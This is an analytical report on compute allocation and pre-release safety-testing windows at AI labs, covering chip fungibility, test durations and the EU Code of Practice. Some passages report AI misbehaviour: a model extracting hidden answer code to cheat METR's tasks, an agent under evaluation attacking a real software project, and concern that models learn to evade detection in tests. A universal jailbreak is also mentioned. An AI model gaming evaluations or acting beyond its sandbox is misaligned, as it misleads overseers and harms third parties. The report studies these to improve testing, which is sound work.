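If teams can carry over unused compute without a limit, they can end up with claims to more than the lab can deliver. Suppose all the teams at the lab with 10,000 chips save a tenth of their allocation for three quarters. The lab delivers 900,000 chip-days a quarter, so by the start of the fourth quarter the teams have saved 270,000. Their usual allocations for that quarter bring the total to 1.17 million. If the teams all try to use their full claims before the end of the year, the lab has to turn down almost a quarter of them, so teams can no longer rely on getting the chip-days they saved.

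The teams that saved chip-days also got no use from them when they were available. In the best case, other teams ran jobs on the idle chips. The German Climate Computing Centre tells users that expired time usually isn't wasted, because other projects can run jobs in it. But if the other teams were also saving, 90,000 chip-days would go unused every quarter.

To avoid this, MARCC, a university computing centre in Maryland, renews each group's allocation continuously instead of all at once every three months, so unused hours lapse gradually. A group that uses its hours quickly waits only a short time for more, and unused hours can't build up into a large claim. Groups' time doesn't all expire on the same day, which should also reduce the temptation to rush. RWTH Aachen's three-month limit has much the same effect.

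These arguments apply mainly to teams with many chips. If an evaluation team with 24 chips saved its entire allocation for a quarter, it would have 2,160 chip-days, or 0.24% of what the invented lab delivers that quarter. Managers could let such a team carry over all its unused compute and still make large allocations lapse. They would need to limit the carryover if evaluation teams grew much bigger, or if other teams began to describe their experiments as evaluations.

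None of the leading AI labs appears to have published a rule on whether unused compute lapses or carries over. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter in 2024, but teams don't necessarily lose unused compute at a quarterly review. Managers may give a team the same number of chips again, so that a run that needs ten more days can continue into the next quarter, or they may notice idle chips and give the team fewer. A team that doesn't know which to expect has almost as much reason to hurry as one whose allocation will certainly lapse.

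## When one chip cannot replace another

A team that carries 10,000 chip-days into the next quarter may get them back on different chips. Two kinds of chip are fungible for a job if it runs equally well on either, but often they aren't. The software may not work on the new chips, or the model may not fit into their memory. The servers may be too far apart in the data centre's network, or the site may suit training better than serving customers. A budget that counts only chip-hours doesn't record these differences.

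### Chip type and software

Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, but its retail business was still short of H100 servers in late 2024. Amazon didn't expect Trainium to meet the demand before the end of 2025, according to Business Insider's account of internal documents. A central system like Project Greenland can only allocate chips that Amazon has and that the waiting team can use.

Software was probably part of the obstacle. *HetGPU* (2025) explains that a program compiled for Nvidia's GPUs can't run on AMD's or Intel's because the chips use different instructions. Trainium has its own compiler. Amazon may also have had few Trainium chips to spare. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Anthropic would use considerably more Trainium chips than Amazon needed for its own products, such as Alexa. It also reported problems in assembling the servers.

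When a team receives a different kind of chip, the number it needs to replace its old ones depends on the job. Ontiveros and colleagues compared Trainium2 with Nvidia's GB200. According to the chips' specifications, the GB200 performs 2,500 trillion operations a second and reads 8,000 gigabytes a second from memory, while Trainium2 performs 667 trillion and reads 2,900. To replace 100 GB200s, a team would need about 375 Trainium2 chips if arithmetic speed limits the job, or about 276 if memory speed does. Real chips fall short of these specifications, so the true numbers could be quite different.

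Programs that run on a new chip may still behave differently there. Engineers at Meta moved 16 kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, from GPUs to the company's own MTIA chip. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that 11 worked directly and ran fast enough to use. But some GPU code relied on behaviour that the programming language doesn't define. When a program skipped values beyond the edge of its data, certain GPUs filled the gaps with zeros, while MTIA left whatever was already in memory. A program that relies on those zeros can finish normally on MTIA and return wrong numbers.

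### Memory

Two chips can be almost equally fast at arithmetic and still differ in what they can run. AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200 belong to the same generation and have nearly the same peak speed, but the AMD chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and the Nvidia chip 180. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on both. The MI350X could keep all the intermediate results of each training step and processed 96.4 examples a second. The B200 had to discard many of those results and calculate them again later, so it managed only 71.5. A job that takes 1,000 chip-hours on the AMD chip would take about 1,350 on the other, although a conversion based on arithmetic speed would treat the two as equal. (Public reports that convert all chips into one unit have the same problem.)

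The chip with more memory isn't always faster. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, also compared the chips on ten of Meta's recommendation models, using equal numbers of chips and the same batch sizes. The MI350X averaged 101.2% of the B200's speed, but the figure ranged from 82% to 130% depending on the model. The slowest result was largely due to a number format that the B200 supports directly and the MI350X has to emulate. If a manager replaces B200s with the same number of MI350Xs, the average team keeps about the same compute, but the team with that model loses almost a fifth of its compute.

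Memory also determines how many evaluations can run at once. The next table uses the 24 chips from the Shanghai AI Laboratory example and a 123-billion-parameter model, which occupies 246 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the model | Tests that 24 chips can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 4 | 6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 2 | 12 |
| AMD MI350X | 288 GB | 1 | 24 |

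These chip counts are minimums, because a test also needs memory for the text it is processing. With long inputs, the single MI350X might not have enough memory.

Combining different chips in one job doesn't solve the problem. Schedulers that mix faster and slower chips usually divide a model's layers in proportion to speed. *MemX* (2026) argues that this fails when the chips come from different vendors, because a faster chip doesn't necessarily have more memory. Suppose a model has 60 layers of 4 gigabytes each, and the lab pairs a fast chip with 140 gigabytes of memory with one that has half the speed but 200 gigabytes. By speed, the fast chip should take 40 layers, but those need 160 gigabytes, so it can hold only 35. The slow chip then has to take 25 layers instead of 20, and every training step takes 25% longer than planned.

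### Position in the network

A large training run also needs chips that are close to one another. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* describes a cluster of more than 2,000 servers, each with eight GPUs. Switches connect the servers in a rack, more switches connect several racks into a group called a minipod, and a top layer connects the minipods. Data transfer slowed as a job spread over more minipods, by up to 17% for operations involving many GPUs and up to 70% for direct transfers between two GPUs. Placement within a minipod changed training speed by at most 0.3%.

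The researchers built a scheduler, Arnold, that chooses servers to suit how a particular run exchanges data. In a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs, it raised training speed by 10.6% compared with an earlier system. At that rate, a run that takes 30 days with Arnold would have taken about 33 with the earlier system. Arnold can place a run well only if the right servers are free when the run starts, so it begins to clear a zone for the run in advance.

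In the paper's simulation, Arnold learns at 18:00 that a run needing more than 1,200 servers will arrive at 22:00. It solves an optimisation problem to pick the servers, then applies the following rules to every other job in the queue:

- A job that allows preemption may start, because the scheduler can stop it when the run arrives.
- Any other job goes outside the zone if there is room.
- If there isn't, it may enter the zone only if it should finish before 22:00.
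- All remaining jobs wait for the next round.

To apply the 22:00 rule, Arnold predicts a job's duration in ten-minute steps from facts known beforehand, such as the number of GPUs requested and the owner's department. A 40-minute evaluation that arrives at 21:00 can use the zone, while one that arrives at 21:30 probably has to wait. A wrong prediction either leaves chips idle or leaves a job still running when the chips are needed.

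The share of servers in use fell from 90% to below half over these four hours. If it fell evenly to half in a cluster of 2,000 servers, the cluster lost about 1,600 server-hours, or 12,800 chip-hours. This is small compared with the three days, or more than 700,000 chip-hours, that better placement saves a month-long run. The lab would also have to free 1,200 servers for such a run even if their position didn't matter. But the training team benefits from the faster run while other teams wait longer in the queue. The idle time slightly exceeds the 12,000 chip-hours that the invented evaluation team lacked on launch day, so that team could have done most of its missing work on the idle servers if its tests were short enough.

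Network position mainly limits large training runs, which can't make good use of scattered servers. A test that fits on one server runs as well on a scattered server as in the middle of a minipod, so managers can give evaluators the scattered servers without slowing such tests. The paper also suggests that a lab could prepare for hardware failures by reserving spare GPUs near a large run and letting preemptible jobs use them until a training server breaks. This might help evaluators, whose tests could run there for weeks, though a failure in the training run might stop them at any moment.

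### Sites for training and sites for customers

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a location may be great for training but not for inference. European data rules, for example, can prevent a company from sending a European customer's request to Texas and back, even if the customer doesn't mind waiting. A training run doesn't handle customer requests, so a lab can put it wherever land and power are available.

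Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic divided its chips this way in 2025. AWS was finishing three campuses with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's training, while Google Cloud served most of Anthropic's customers. But a lab can use the same chips for both training and serving customers. Albergotti reported that Anthropic trained on some Trainium chips in the evening and gave them back to customers during the day.

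Evaluators can use distant chips more easily than customers can, because a delay of a fraction of a second rarely affects a test. A remote training site could suit them well. But tests of AI agents also need CPUs, and Nadella pointed out that AI workloads depend on storage and databases too. If a training site has few of these, available GPUs won't be enough to run the test.

### Whether a test result carries over

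Anthropic serves its Claude models on Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same answer quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Servers set up for very long inputs | Affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour |
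| Wrong setting | TPUs | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Compiler error | TPUs | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |

The compiler error shows how hardware can change a model's behaviour even when its parameters stay the same. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks among the likely ones. Claude calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Steps at different precisions could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of the selection. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. When its engineers rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, they exposed another error, in a fast method for finding the most probable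 tokens. The method gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

A safety test passed on GPUs might therefore need repeating on TPUs. Suppose a model is asked for help with a weapon, and the first word of a refusal has a 95% probability. If a fault removes that word, the model samples from the remaining 5%, which may include the first word of a helpful answer. This is an inference from how the fault worked. Anthropic doesn't report that any of the faults weakened a refusal.

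Anthropic also does not say that it repeats every safety test on every kind of chip, but it writes that any infrastructure change requires careful validation "across all platforms and configurations", and that its validation ordinarily includes safety evaluations. The wrong-server fault suggests that testing each configuration matters too, because the fault had nothing to do with the type of chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) similarly found that changing the version, patches or settings of the software on Huawei's Ascend chips could alter a model's correctness without any warning.

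A repeat needn't cover the whole test programme. If a fault spoils 0.8% of answers at random, a sample of *n* questions will include at least one spoiled answer with probability

1 − 0.992<sup>*n*</sup>

which reaches 95% at about 373 questions. That is cheap, but somebody also has to notice the spoiled answer. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, so some testing will need compute long after the launch. An evaluation team whose quota covers only Nvidia GPUs can't do its share of this work on TPUs.

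### The case for a fungible fleet

Microsoft thinks a company can avoid many of these problems by planning for them. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft needs "fungibility of the fleet" to handle every stage of AI work, from training to serving customers, and CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that he told investors much the same. In a post about a new data centre in Atlanta, he described a fungible fleet as infrastructure that can serve any workload, anywhere, "on fit-for-purpose accelerators". He included evaluation pipelines among the workloads.

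The term "fit-for-purpose" implies that the chips differ. Microsoft can move work around because its fleet is large enough to have a suitable chip somewhere, but a small team with a fixed quota doesn't have that choice. Part of Microsoft's flexibility also comes from buying Nvidia's chips, which, as Nadella said, run all models. Microsoft accepted slower growth in exchange for this flexibility. It stopped work on some planned sites, partly to avoid being stuck for years with one generation of chips when later ones would need different power and cooling. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for the company's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

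Meta's experience gives stronger evidence that different chips can become interchangeable. The company now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips. When it trained the same model on AMD and Nvidia chips, the final results were almost identical. Zhang and colleagues write that AI agents have greatly reduced the work of switching, since they can compile a program, read the error messages and keep fixing it until it works. But tuning then made training on the AMD chips up to 1.5 times as fast as the first working version, so a team that had to start on the day it received the chips might get only two thirds of the speed it would eventually reach.

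Meta's move to AMD GPUs also took time. It began running finished models on them in 2024. Two years later, just over 60% of its production models, weighted by the resources they need, could run on them. Meta may have had no reason to move the rest, so this doesn't measure how fast a company could switch in an emergency.

Small jobs can move much faster. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, asked an AI agent to move ten research projects to TPUs. Eight passed the researchers' test: the original paper's main claim still held or, if it had already failed on the GPU, the TPU gave the same result. The agent's work cost $2 to $23 per project, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. The agent had to give up if nothing ran after ten attempts or three hours, which suggests the jobs were small. Each project had at least one experiment that fitted on a single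 chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the results are weak evidence about moving a frontier model.

Even at this scale, 53 of the 70 attempts to run the projects failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In one project, the agent moved the training to four TPU chips and reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. A software library was limiting the size of each chip's corrections to the model before averaging them, which changed the training. Sun and colleagues recommend checking every migration against an independent run of the original, on the hardware setup that the team will use.

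Moving software to less common chips may take longer. *KernelGenBench* (2026) had AI systems write kernels for six hardware platforms. One system produced correct kernels 87% of the time on Nvidia's chips and 25% on Iluvatar CoreX's. None of these studies measures how long it takes to move a safety evaluation. A few days seems plausible for moving a small test to a well-supported chip, with much of that time spent checking that the test still measures the same thing.

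### Enough chip-hours of the wrong kind

In the invented lab with a launch on day 90, the evaluation team with a quota of 200 chips had 15 days left after the late training run and needed 10 of them to finish its tests. If half of its chips are of a type its tests don't support, the team can use only 100, even though the budget still shows 200. It will then be 12,000 chip-hours short on launch day.

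It can try to move the tests. Let *d* be the number of days this takes, including the checks, and *s* the speed of the other chips relative to the ones the team already uses. The team finishes in time if

100 × 24 × *s* × (15 − *d*) ≥ 12,000

| Speed of the other chips | Most days the move can take |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10 |
| Half | 5 |
| One third | 0 |

If the other chips run the tests at a third of the speed, the team must finish moving its tests to them before the model arrives. An extra 50 chips of the right type would also solve the problem, since they would provide 18,000 chip-hours in 15 days. A manager who sees 200 chips in the budget may not understand why the team is asking for more.

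Delays also matter more when a test needs scarce chips. In another hypothetical case, a safety team wants to retrain a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards, which takes two days on 1,000 large-memory chips in the same part of the network. The lab has such chips free on 1 and 2 June, before a 30-day training run takes all of them on 3 June. If the model arrives one day late, the team can't finish the test before the training run starts and has to wait until 3 July, so a one-day delay postpones the test by 32 days. If the test could run on any 1,000 chips, the team could probably use others and start only a day late.

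The lab could delay the large run by a day instead. With 8,000 chips reserved for that run, the delay would hold up 192,000 chip-hours of training to allow 48,000 chip-hours of testing, and managers might well refuse. The lab could also split the test into two parts, if the team can save its progress after the first day.

An allocation for a safety team would therefore be more useful if it specified the type of chip, the memory, the dates and any need for neighbouring servers, as well as the number of chip-hours. If a late model leaves an evaluation team's chips idle, the team could prepare a fallback by getting its tests running on a second type of chip, using an older model whose results it already knows.

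## How long safety tests have been given before release

An evaluation team with enough chips of the right type still needs time between receiving a model and its launch. Labs seldom publish how long testers get. Most known figures come from leaks to newspapers, outside evaluators, and system cards, the reports in which labs describe a new model's abilities and risks. The figures range from three working days to six months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

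### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

People who argue that test windows have shrunk usually point to three OpenAI models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 after six months of testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is consistent with OpenAI's system card, which says the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but doesn't say how long each expert had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes this passage in a list of known test periods. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries, so it is less reliable than the documents it quotes.

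OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The company's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, had compressed its evaluations into a single week, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

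A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests of GPT-4o took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and that it was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they worried that OpenAI had treated the tests as an afterthought, which would matter more with a model that failed them.

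That week was only part of the testing. miclchen quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. This gave them about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. GPT-4o was therefore tested for one week or ten before launch, depending on which tests one counts. The six months for GPT-4 presumably cover its whole testing programme, so comparing them with the single week for GPT-4o is misleading.

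In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. According to The Decoder's summary, testers had only days to evaluate o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month.

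At least one tester had longer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that it worked on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, for "only three weeks", while OpenAI's system card lists the period as 15 days. The newspaper's sources may be right about other testers, since a lab can give different groups different amounts of time.

### What outside evaluators report

The next table draws on miclchen's list. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

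| Release | Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
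| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing windows in the table have not shrunk steadily. METR had much more time with GPT-5 in 2025 than with o1-preview in 2024, and wrote in its GPT-5 report that it received access four weeks before release. But both windows for 2026 are short. The table omits models with no published duration, which could have had longer windows or none at all.

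Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Because this window was short and Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop experiments, it decided not to give a formal assessment. More chips wouldn't have changed this decision, because Apollo hadn't yet developed the experiments.

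UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards for all kinds of dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepts that the repaired safeguards may be robust but objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for it. He doesn't say whether the institute lacked time, access or something else.

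Evaluators often test an early version of a model. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Sharing an early version gives evaluators more time, but makes it less certain that their results apply to the released model. If an early version can help design a virus, the final one probably can too. Safeguards are more likely than capabilities to change in the last weeks, so a jailbreak test on an early version soon goes out of date.

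OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model of June 2026, along with a "railfree" version. METR (2026) doesn't state how many days METR had to test them. OpenAI also released the model in stages, which makes the end of the test window less clear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks. Testing can continue between the preview and general release, while relatively few people use the model.

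METR's account also shows why outsiders should treat evaluators' statements with some care. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on non-public information. An evaluator in this position may also need the lab's permission to reveal how little time it had for testing.

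Anthropic gave UK AISI no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launching it to approved partners only on 1 September 2026, the Financial Times reported. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, similar US organisations did have access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. UK AISI did test OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that month, so labs haven't stopped cooperating with it altogether.

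These testing periods all come before a release, but a lab's staff may use a model long before customers do. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Such an evaluation has its own testing period, during which the lab's own researchers wait for the result.

### What made the windows short

The Washington Post's sources blame a fixed launch date for the short time given to test GPT-4o. The preparedness team's representative said he realised in April that time would be tight. His team then held "dry runs" so that testing could begin "the moment we have the model". This suggests that the team expected to receive the model shortly before the launch, perhaps because training or later refinement took longer than planned. But nobody in the article says that training ran late or blames a lack of chips.

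Some of the team's preparations were meant to save people's time. The company scheduled human evaluators in several cities, for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse the results. A larger chip quota might have sped up the automated tests, but the advisers would still have had to rush their review.

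William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a broader pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o was released, so he was presumably describing earlier products. His account supports the view that launch dates put pressure on safety work more than once, but it isn't separate evidence about GPT-4o.

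According to The Decoder, the Financial Times' sources on o3 said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with its competitors Meta, Google and xAI. They also mentioned insufficient resources, which could mean a lack of chips for testing, but also of staff or money.

Competition and a fixed launch date often occur together, because a lab that fears a rival may choose an early date. Its testers then work towards that date even if the rival is late. The two problems have different remedies, though. OpenAI could have solved the problem with GPT-4o by delaying one launch. If rivals launch as soon as they can, a lab that delays may lose customers, and it will face the same choice with the next model.

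The reasons for outside evaluators' short windows are less clear. Anthropic described its arrangement with the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround", but this doesn't explain the haste. Internal compute allocation could contribute. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection over which outside software sends requests to the model, and in such tests the model normally runs on chips that the lab provides. If the lab limits how many requests an evaluator may send per minute, it also limits how much of its compute the evaluator can use. No evaluator in these accounts blames a request limit for a short or unfinished test.

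### Which parts of a test more chips can speed up

A team with enough chips can run a thousand separate test questions at the same time, but it can't speed up the rest of its work this way. Experts try one approach, look at the model's reply and decide what to try next. If they find a fault, engineers have to repair it, and somebody has to test the repair.

The invented lab from the beginning needs 48,000 chip-hours for its safety tests. Suppose that people also need eight days to read results, repair faults and check the repairs, and that none of this overlaps with the main test runs. With *h* days of human work, *W* chip-hours of test runs and a quota of *q* chips, the total number of days is

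*h* + *W* / (24 × *q*)

| Test quota | Test runs | Human work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 20 days | 8 days | 28 days |
| 200 chips | 10 days | 8 days | 18 days |
| 400 chips | 5 days | 8 days | 13 days |
| 1,600 chips | 1.25 days | 8 days | 9.25 days |

The lab's late training run leaves 15 days for safety testing before launch. To finish testing in that time, the team needs 286 chips, up from 134 when the human work isn't counted. Managers can still keep the launch date by granting more chips. But if the run were late enough to leave only a week, the team would miss the deadline even with every chip the lab owns.

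Some of the work overlaps, because people can read the first results while later tests run. More staff can also share the reading. But two engineers who both need to understand the same fault may not fix it twice as fast as one.

The result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on human judgement about how to count the model's attempts to cheat. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

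| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| Not at all: it discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

With more chips, METR could have repeated the tasks and perhaps narrowed the intervals, but this wouldn't have settled which rule was right. Discarding attempts with cheating had already left no data for several of the long tasks, and if the model kept cheating, people would have to redesign the tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. METR doesn't attribute any of these problems to the length of the test window.

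More testing time wouldn't solve every problem either. METR worries that later models may behave well in tests because they have learned to avoid detection. It writes that evaluators can't check for this in traditional pre-release tests, because they need deep access to the lab's internal systems. An evaluator with 60 days and access to the finished model would still lack the records of how the model behaved inside the company.

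### How many tokens an attempt may use

A shortage of compute can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may process on a task. If the model reaches the limit, they stop it and count the attempt as a failure, even if it was about to succeed. Raising the limit therefore tends to raise the measured ability.

Token limits for difficult tasks can be very high. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 5 on simulated attacks against computer networks, according to onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. That figure doesn't show how much worse the model would have done with fewer tokens.

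The next table uses invented numbers to show the possible effect. A model attempts ten tasks. It needs fewer than 10 million tokens for four, 10 to 50 million for three, 50 to 100 million for two, and more than 100 million for the last. It processes 1,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output.

| Limit per attempt | Tasks solved | Longest possible attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 4 of 10 | 2.8 hours |
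| 50 million tokens | 7 of 10 | 13.9 hours |
| 100 million tokens | 9 of 10 | 27.8 hours |

A team with plenty of chips can run all ten tasks at once, but an attempt that needs 100 million tokens still takes more than a day. If a software fault spoils the attempt in its last hour, repeating it takes another day. A team with three working days could fit in two such rounds at most. To finish in time, it might choose the lower limit of 10 million tokens and report that the model solved only four tasks, even though an attacker with a month could use more tokens.

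Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Some developers count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts, and some use flexible token limits in their cyber tests, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, it has a chance of

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%

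of succeeding at least once in five. The same model therefore scores 10% or 41%, depending on how many attempts the evaluators count. The five attempts use five times as much compute, but they needn't take any longer, because they can run side by side.

Evaluators also need time to make their own tests safe. Four days after UK AISI's results on Opus 5 appeared in July 2026, an AI agent in one of the institute's evaluations attacked a real open-source software project, according to a blog post by onyxdigital. Onyxdigital attributes the attack to a failure to use the published results when planning how to contain the models under test, a problem that more tokens or chips would not have fixed.

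### The 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice

The best-known standard for how much time safety testers should get comes from the European Union. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to giving their evaluation teams several resources.

| Resource | What the teams receive |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results |
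| Compute | A budget that allows for sufficiently long runs, runs in parallel and repeats |
| Staff | "Adequate staffing", which outside evaluators may confirm for themselves |
| Engineering | Support for finding software faults or refusals that make a model look less able than it is |

The Code gives a number only for the first. Its example of appropriate time is that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. The appropriate time depends on the risk and on how new the method is. The 20 days also include designing the tests, which a team can do before the model arrives. Describing the example as a minimum of 20 days with the finished model, as people sometimes do, therefore goes further than the wording.

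The Code requires "adequate" compute budgets but doesn't specify a number of chip-hours or a share of the lab's total. A separate provision makes this somewhat stricter by requiring evaluators to match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, for example by adapting request limits or the compute the model uses during a test. If plausible attackers could use 100 million tokens per attempt, a lab that tested with 10 million would have trouble defending its budget as adequate.

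The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice concerns models with systemic risk, such as those that might help people make biological weapons or that humans might lose control of. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website about the EU's AI Act, the chapter's chairs assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Code is voluntary, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but signing isn't conclusive proof. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have a two-year grace period, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

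Signatories must complete the full assessment before they place a model on the EU market. During development, they may use lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards in the table, and they needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A lab can therefore use a model internally before the full tests are finished, if it judges the risks acceptable.

Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, with the same kinds of time and resources, unless one of two exceptions applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them. A lab may do without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. (This is a different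 period from the 20 days for testing, although the number is the same.)

The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one the lab has already assessed. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the lab must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm. Similar overall capability isn't enough. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model not more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 could still be better at one dangerous task and worse at several harmless ones, so Anthropic would need evidence on each risk to use the exception. Anthropic did not necessarily rely on the exception, and UK AISI did test an early version of Opus 5.

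The windows in the earlier table look short compared with the Code's example. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Only METR's access to GPT-5 comes close. It began on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, and METR's evaluation took three weeks of that time. The shorter windows don't prove that a lab ignored the Code, because the evaluators may have spent weeks preparing before they received the model. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the Code, at least if the lab was relying on Apollo for its outside evaluation, because Apollo didn't have the time it needed to develop experiments.

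The EU can check this, though outsiders may not be able to. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes the access and other resources they gave their own evaluation teams and outside evaluators. If the descriptions were detailed enough, officials could compare how many days and how much compute several labs gave their evaluators.

### The cost of waiting

A minimum test period would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. For example, defenders would wait longer for a model that could help them find and repair software faults. A period long enough to test for a new kind of risk would also be excessive for a small update to a well-understood model.

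A testing period of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, may delay a launch by less than its full length. In the invented lab, training ended on day 75, so a full period of testing would end on day 103, 13 days after the planned launch on day 90. If the team did half the work in advance, by designing its tests and trying them on an older model, it would need only 14 calendar days after training and would finish on day 89, one day before the planned launch.

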